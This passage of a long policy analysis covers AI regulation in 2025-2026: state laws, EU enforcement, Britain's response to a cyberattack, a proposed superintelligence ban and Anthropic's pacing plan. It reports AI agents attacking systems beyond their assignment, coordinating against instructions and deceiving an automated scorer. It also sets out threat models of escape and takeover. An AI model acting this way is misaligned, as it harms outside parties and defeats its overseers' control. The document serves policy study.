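The explanation that company and agency interests drove government action is the hardest to test, since almost any decision benefits someone. It predicts voluntary promises, rules that the largest companies already follow, and bigger budgets and wider powers for security agencies. The best evidence against it would be a binding rule that the companies had fought.

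### The dates

| Decision | Date | What had happened by then | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Neither Mythos nor the Hugging Face attack | A proposal revised after a veto |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Neither Mythos nor the Hugging Face attack | A proposal already under way |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed before July 2026 | No Hugging Face attack | A proposal already under way |
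| British ministers' letter to businesses | 15 April 2026 | Mythos, eight days earlier | Evidence of capability |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Mythos, but no Hugging Face attack | Evidence of capability; interests for the terms |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Mythos and the Hugging Face attack | A timetable set in 2024 |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Also the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation | Incidents and testimony; interests for the terms |
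| Burnham's promise to put AI first at the G20 | September 2026 | Mythos and the Hugging Face attack | Unclear |
| Burnham's four guardrails | 30 November 2026 | Also the attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry | Expert advice; the attack for urgency |

The dates in the table rule out some causes, because an event cannot cause a decision made before it. The Hugging Face attack came too late to explain the decisions in the first five rows, and Coxon's resignation came too late to explain those in the first six. The dates help much less from September onwards, because by then several possible causes had occurred within ten weeks.

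### The American states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. During that year, experts he had appointed published a report on frontier AI policy, and Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, made the second one milder. He dropped the requirement that developers be able to switch a model off and the liability provisions that had alarmed the industry.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and may not punish staff who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Most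 of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 ran on such a model. California had already legislated on a weakness that most people noticed only after the attack, and the June federal order still left it out.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, the same month Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also came before the Hugging Face attack, though Mythos could have helped it pass, given its date.

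Kingdon's theory explains these laws better than any of the five explanations, none of which accounts for them well. The proposals had been circulating since 2024, and in his veto message Newsom had all but invited another attempt. Federal inaction kept the policy window open for states. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Company interests help explain why SB 53 was milder than its predecessor. Anthropic endorsed it, and large developers had already promised to publish the kind of safety policies it requires.

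Some of the policy ideas of 2026 were already available in early 2025. That February, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813. Its original version would have had state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. By autumn 2026, outside verification had become a theme of the White House Accord and of British policy.

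### Europe's timetable

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission can now demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

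The EU fixed the date in 2024, when it adopted the act, so this was not a swift reaction, although the two dates alone might suggest one. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice that developers can follow to meet the duties has listed loss of control as a risk since July 2025.

The events of 2026 probably also don't explain why the EU kept these powers on schedule while postponing other parts of the act. In November 2025, five months before Mythos, the Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by a year or more, but left the enforcement date for general-purpose models alone. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause covering both sets of rules. They got much of what they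 wanted on high-risk systems but nothing on enforcement against general-purpose models, which is one of the clearer cases of a government acting against commercial pressure. Events may have more influence on how strictly the Commission uses its powers, because it has discretion there.

### Britain before the November attack

Britain is the best test of these explanations because its policy changed within a few months and the prime minister explained why. AISI had kept testing models while ministers preferred to talk about growth. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments. No model in the institute's tests had behaved harmfully of its own accord, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Within a year, AISI had recorded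 models attacking targets outside their assignment.

Proposals for regulation were also available. In December 2025 LabourList, a site close to the governing party, published *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, which argued for a law, but ministers did not take it up.

British ministers responded quickly to Mythos, however. On 15 April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models could do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked the warning to AISI's findings on Mythos. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, also published a letter in the Financial Times. This response fits the capability explanation closely, because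 the government's own testers had produced findings about hacking and ministers asked businesses to improve their defences against it.

The wider politics did not change. In June, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told London Tech Week that he would not "remove the guardrails completely", but the dangers he mentioned were communities left behind, wealth and power in fewer hands, and children less safe online (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). He resigned on 22 June. Before the handover, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Andy Burnham, the likely successor, did not treat AI as a priority in itself and that Burnham's team was trying to fit it into other plans.

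Foreign policy experts were more worried about dependence on the United States, which had just shown that it could cut other countries off from an American model. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised the next prime minister to build up national strengths and alliances. Concern about dependence gives a middle-sized power a reason to seek influence over AI whether or not it expects a catastrophe. None of the five explanations fully covers this reason.

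Burnham took office on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission. By 21 July he had made Kanishka Narayan the country's first dedicated AI minister, according to the University of Salford's *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI Minister* (2026). The timing makes it unlikely that the appointment was a response to the attack. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a seat in the Cabinet.

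### September: warnings but no bill

Insiders' testimony reached Parliament on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, when Burnham faced questions in the Commons about the dangers of AI. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it "could be the source of solutions", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The reported refusal exposed a weakness in the system, which still depended on the companies' consent.

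The government's September update on its AI plans contained no bill on frontier models. Later that month Burnham told the UN General Assembly that frontier laboratories were a "multiplier of risk" and offered Britain as a neutral mediator between rival countries. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of the largest economies in 2027. By 28 September several heads of state had issued a joint call for control of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's policy director responded to the call in Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*.

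At the Labour Party's conference, a journalist asked Narayan about Coxon's claim. He replied that governments had to take such warnings seriously and "harden and build your defenses", and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, also reported that Narayan was much more focused on cyberattacks. He was concerned about biological and chemical risk too, and about models that go beyond their instructions, but he thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to get from there to human extinction. The testimony had drawn attention to the subject, but the minister treated it as a security problem of the kind his government already knew how to handle.

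### What is known about the attack on the work and pensions ministry

On Thursday 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took its online services down after an attack. The DWP spends more than any other British department, mostly on pensions and benefits. Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data, although some of the affected systems held it.

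Four days later, Burnham told MPs on the Commons Liaison Committee that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI. He then said the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", though his office wrote only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" this. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, said he also believed AI tools had enabled the attack, but neither gave much evidence.

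Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that the British government has not named a suspect or the agency that judged AI to be involved. Nor has the government said whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) adds that officials have not identified the tools or methods, and cautions against treating the assessment as a finished forensic investigation. The attack's speed is a reasonable ground for suspecting AI involvement, but ordinary automated tools are also fast.

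The background makes the claim plausible. Since September, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, study the results and try again. These attacks exploited known weaknesses and gave criminals no new abilities, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Burnham said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no totals. Some of the rise may reflect better recognition, because the NCSC published guidance on these attacks that month.

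Even if investigators confirm the government's account, the attack will count as misuse unless nobody ordered it. That makes it poor evidence for the danger Burnham went on to describe, AI that escapes human control.

### The letter to Burnham

The warning about that danger came from a four-page letter dated 29 November, which the AI Security Institute (2026) published the next day at Burnham's request. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who lead the institute, wrote the letter, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026). They said AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be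 adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

De Zoete and Burnikell argued that danger would arise well before full automation. If AI writes more code than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check it, and missed errors could affect the next generation of models. Inc. Russia (2026) summarised their evidence. Anthropic reported that its Claude models did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

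The November warning acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and that many of its figures came from the companies' own assessments. In April, by contrast, AISI had itself measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The November evidence was therefore harder to separate from the interests of the companies that supplied it.

### What moved Burnham

Commentators mostly credited the attack and the letter together. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who wrote that it had taken both to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, and the Financial Times, which described AI as "largely peripheral" for him in July.

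Burnham gave a broader account. According to the transcript published by committee member Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he attributed his intervention to AISI, other leaders and conversations with AI companies, where some people had told him that governments needed to step in. He had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 28 November, two days after the attack. A prime minister has reason to prefer this version, since following expert advice looks better than reacting to a hack. But parts of it can be checked. He had promised in September, two months before the attack, to put AI first at the G20, and about a fortnight before the hearing Byrne's committee had published many of the principles he adopted.

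Burnham put forward four principles, or guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

He wants the G20 to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The first three respond much more to the letter and the summer's incidents than to the attack on the DWP. In response to the attack, he ordered an investigation, an expert review at the department and a check of cyber defences across government, all of which would have made sense whether or not the attackers had used AI.

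Company interests had some influence, though how much is unclear. Eastern Eye's *We're at the tipping point* reports that Amodei publicly backed Burnham's call. International principles without penalties place little burden on a company and also apply to its competitors. Byrne, who was more suspicious, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept the principles.

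### Whether legislation has followed

By 4 December Britain had no law on frontier AI, and the government had not announced a bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions only the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. That bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It regulates organisations that might be attacked, not AI developers. The government's only new promise is an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services, so a department such as the Department for Work and Pensions might remain exempt.

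The other steps are administrative. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will draft voluntary standards for monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. A National Cyber Action Plan, which the government has delayed several times, is due on 9 December.

In Kingdon's terms, Britain has a recognised problem, a prime minister who wants to act and a set of principles, but no bill ready to pass. American states, by contrast, had bills ready before most people saw the problem. This helps explain why the governments that spoke most about catastrophe in late 2026 had fewer binding rules than those that had legislated in a year when the subject drew less attention.

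### Which explanation fits which decision

Evidence of capability best explains the British warning in April and the American order in June. Both came within eight weeks of Mythos and dealt with hacking, the ability that had caused the alarm. The interests of companies and agencies explain the June order's terms better than its date, since the order kept reviews voluntary and gave the NSA more power.

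Incidents and testimony together best explain the alarm in Congress and the subject of the White House Accord, in which companies promised that their models would not break into other people's systems. Wiblin believes the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The two events came too close together to measure their effects separately, and Coxon used the attack in his argument. By December they had changed what politicians said, but Congress had passed no law in response. Voter pressure does not clearly explain any of these decisions, though it probably made them less risky for the politicians.

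Expert advice was the main reason for Burnham's guardrails. The attack on the DWP probably made him speak more urgently and gave him a larger audience. The causes of the state laws and European enforcement predate 2026.

These judgements rest largely on timing and content, and a sequence of events cannot by itself prove cause. Burnham might have said much the same on 30 November if nobody had attacked the DWP. Comparing governments helps a little. The American and British governments learned of the Hugging Face attack on the same day, yet Trump rejected international guardrails while Burnham proposed them, so the attack alone cannot explain the difference. Britain's greater testing capacity may be part of the explanation. AISI's American counterpart has about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The two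 leaders' views of the race with China may also have contributed. Internal documents would be better evidence. If drafts of Burnham's statement from before 26 November already contained the four guardrails, the attack could have affected only how and when he presented them.

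## The case for a ban on superintelligence

By December 2026 no government had banned companies from building superintelligence. Burnham's guardrails, the White House Accord and the European rules are all meant to make AI development safer, on the assumption that companies will keep making more capable systems. Supporters of a ban reject this assumption because they expect superintelligence to escape its makers' control, and they don't think audits or incident reports make it acceptable to build.

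Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, make the fullest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Stuart Russell, who had criticised the Paris statement, described the problem of control earlier, in *Human Compatible* (2019). In outline, the argument runs:

1. Nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers.
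2. Companies are trying to build one anyway, because any company that stops alone expects its rivals to carry on.
3. If control failed, people could not undo the failure and try again.
4. Building should therefore stop until someone has shown that control is possible.

Supporters disagree about how likely disaster is, but the argument requires only that the chance is too high to impose on everyone else.

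### Controlling something more capable than its makers

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers make a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, without directly choosing what the finished model will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers grow such a system rather than build it, and they compare the process to evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sweet food supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, an AI system might appear to share its makers' aims during training and then pursue something else once it has more options.

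Russell adds that even a harmless goal can lead to resistance. A robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to acquire money and computing power. A system much more capable than its supervisors might recognise a test and behave well until they trusted it. Russell is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about a solution. He has proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction, but companies do not build frontier models this way.

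Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use the summer's incidents as evidence for a ban on superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, they quote messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective". In a similar incident at Meta, a model hacked another company after a faulty test set-up gave it internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

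An obvious objection is that these systems are not the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Careless testing explains much of what happened, and OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood the problem. Many who fear superintelligence accept this, including Evan Hubinger, who thought the risk from present models was low. They worry that a method may work on systems people can check and then fail on the first one they can't.

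Developers hope to avoid that gap by improving safety methods gradually and using each generation of AI to help check the next. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can rely on an AI checker whose aims they do not understand. Tests on today's models cannot settle the disagreement. The warning AISI's leaders gave Burnham was about current techniques, and it does not prove that better ones are impossible.

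### Competition and the chance to try again

Statements by company leaders suggest that competition keeps them from slowing down. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A legal ban would remove the fear of domestic rivals, although foreign ones would remain.

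Sanders and Casar also point to promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their safeguards fell behind. They say none of the companies has taken "meaningful steps" to keep those promises. That is too harsh on Anthropic, which had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" and withheld Mythos Preview from the general public. But Anthropic still built the model, and supporters of a ban think the danger begins when a model is built, before any release.

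The argument for a ban differs from the case for ordinary safety regulation in claiming that people would get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot repair after launch. Critics expect smaller accidents to come first and developers to learn from them what to fix. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. It did limited damage and gave OpenAI a warning, but the company had already missed several earlier warnings.

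Sanders sometimes makes a different case. He told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Humanity survived those disasters and learned from them. The risk of another would justify strict licensing, as it does for nuclear power, but a permanent ban needs the stronger claim that humanity might not recover.

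### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter text, the Superintelligence Statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, including Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

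Russell saw this as a call for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, since the technology's own developers say it could cause extinction. He told the Associated Press in December 2026 that the companies' plan was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". He wants developers to prove that their technology is safe, as the makers of aircraft and medicines must, whereas critics of a ban usually place the burden of proof on its supporters.

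The Statement sets no limit on today's AI. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and propose an international treaty to supervise the world's most powerful AI chips. They suggest nobody should be able to run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision, and they would also outlaw research into more efficient training. Sanders and Casar's proposal is stricter than the Statement but milder than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

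### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026. According to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar released the full proposal on 23 September. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both versions were still in committee after the midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

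The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

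Landes reports that a separate, temporary pause would cover the development of advanced AI systems, those whose training takes more than 10^25 operations. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had working rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities from other AI systems.

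Under the bill, individuals who broke its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban, partly through export controls.

The temporary pause has no fixed length, and it could last for years if a department for AI worked slowly or a president did not want it to work at all. Congress built the Department of Homeland Security within months in 2002 and 2003, but largely from existing agencies. A department for AI would have to hire scarce specialists and write rules for a field that changes quickly.

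### How much of the industry the pause would reach

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight in use for each token of training text. For DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Meta and the biology company EvolutionaryScale published figures for their own models.

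| Model | Released | Training operations | Compared with the bill's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, for designing proteins | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | About a tenth |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | A third |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Twice |
| Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times |

A new model on the scale of GPT-4 would therefore fall under the pause, although GPT-4 is more than three years old. By June 2025 Epoch had counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations. A company with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, could reach the threshold in about a month. The pause would stop nearly every leading developer from training its next flagship general-purpose model, but developers could still train many smaller and specialised models. The pause's effect would also depend heavily on whether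 further training of an existing model counted towards the total.

The EU uses the same figure to identify the most powerful general-purpose models, but it requires their developers to assess and report risks, which is far less restrictive than halting development. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on AI risk evaluation sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, which would exclude GPT-4.

Critics say training compute is a poor measure of danger, and the table supports them. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of the training compute. Epoch has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued for three years, developers could match GPT-4 with about a twentieth of its original training compute, well under the threshold. Training compute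 also excludes the computation a model uses to work through a problem after training.

Supporters still favor using compute because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Sanders and Casar do not rely on compute alone, since their ban on dangerous abilities applies separately. Yudkowsky and Soares take the efficiency problem more seriously, so they want a very low limit on chips and a ban on research that would make the limit easier to evade. These measures would mean much more intrusive control over ordinary computing research.

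### What the bill would count as superintelligence

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it as systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under that definition, a prosecutor could have cited his statement to argue that OpenAI had released a banned product.

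The later definition covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This definition is narrower, but a court would still need to know which domains count and whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Hawley's bill gives a court more to test because it also mentions long periods of autonomous operation and the potential for a system to modify itself to escape human control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

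The sponsors' answer is the new department, with its scientific advisers and review of plans before development. That review matters more than the definition, because both parts of the definition describe a finished system. If the argument for a ban is right, it would be too late to find out after training that a system can overthrow the government.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against the rule on precursor characteristics. Current models can deceive people in some tests, and OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated scorer. Sanders and Casar would have the department supervise the removal of such abilities rather than destroy every model that has them. But if developers cannot reliably control what a model learns,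 they may not be able to remove its capacity for deception, and the duty to do so could amount to a ban on some current models.

### The benefits a ban would give up

Opponents say a ban would also mean giving up medical discoveries and economic growth. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Casar answered the medical objection by telling reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Specialised research tools can be fairly small. ESM3, for example, used a tenth of the computation that would trigger the pause. A similar tool could still fall under the separate ban if it helped people design biological weapons.

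The reply covers only part of the loss, because a more capable general-purpose model might help with research that specialised tools cannot do, and patients who die during a long pause would not benefit from a later cure. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, but they think nobody would live to enjoy them if developers built it with today's methods. The disagreement depends on how likely attempts to control superintelligence are to fail, and on how much a pause would reduce that risk.

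### From Sanders to Bannon

The coalition is wider than the bill's two sponsors suggest. Steve Bannon signed the Superintelligence Statement, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sanders objects to the power of "Big Tech oligarchs", and Bannon, on the populist right, shares that complaint. But signing the short Statement does not commit anyone to supporting a new federal department or 20-year prison terms.

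Some supporters of a ban work for AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

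*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives hope to make the ban a test for Democratic presidential candidates. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. Voters' support for such measures is less certain. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed, but says voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had tried to link opposition to data centres with AI safety through a bill to halt data-centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law.

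Irreplaceable, which began its campaign in December, wants to halt all frontier development, not only work on superintelligence. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, thinks a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. He also expects the opposing "let it rip" position to collapse suddenly.

His model, the nuclear freeze movement, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its simple demand won over people who disagreed about much else. In 1982 voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote. The House passed a freeze resolution the following year, but the Senate rejected it. Historians still disagree about how much the movement pushed President Ronald Reagan towards arms control. The movement wanted both countries to stop together, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause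 American development before any treaty existed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to the bill for that reason.

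## The case for slowing development

Some people who share Sanders and Casar's fear of losing control of AI would let development continue, but slowly enough for testing and security to keep up. This approach is called pacing. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest case for pacing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt the last point. Supporters of a ban want evidence that AI can be controlled before anyone builds further, whereas Amodei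 expects developers to learn how to control AI from the models they build, provided they leave enough time to study each one.

### The September essay

Four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call on companies to improve their models more slowly. In their July letter, staff had asked for tools to do this, and Amodei proposed some.

An Anthropic co-founder thought the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so developers can learn from them what goes wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gained "even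 an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time: better day-to-day operations, alignment research, longer testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

One executive changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one person's forecast, but the case for more testing time does not depend on his timeline being right.

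His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wants government support for it. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the essay, but President Trump refused to slow down.

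### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can compare its claims with what its staff do. The evaluator reports incidents, checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examines both the training process and the finished models. At OpenAI, such a person might have reported the warnings that the company missed.

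Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR has evaluated Anthropic from the inside because Anthropic agreed to it. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. thezvi adds that companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. METR can therefore check much more than the public can, and the public has to trust METR's judgement.

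### Five principles for a law

In his November essay Amodei turned to federal legislation, because voluntary promises do not bind the companies that decline to make them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) set out his five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before training a new model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and publicly report serious incidents.
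2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control. A regulator can block a release.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A new frontier model may not help to build later ones until a waiting period has passed.
5. A regulator can block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set thresholds without matching safeguards.

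Several of these rules would reach models that a company never releases, unlike the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order.

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He also says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

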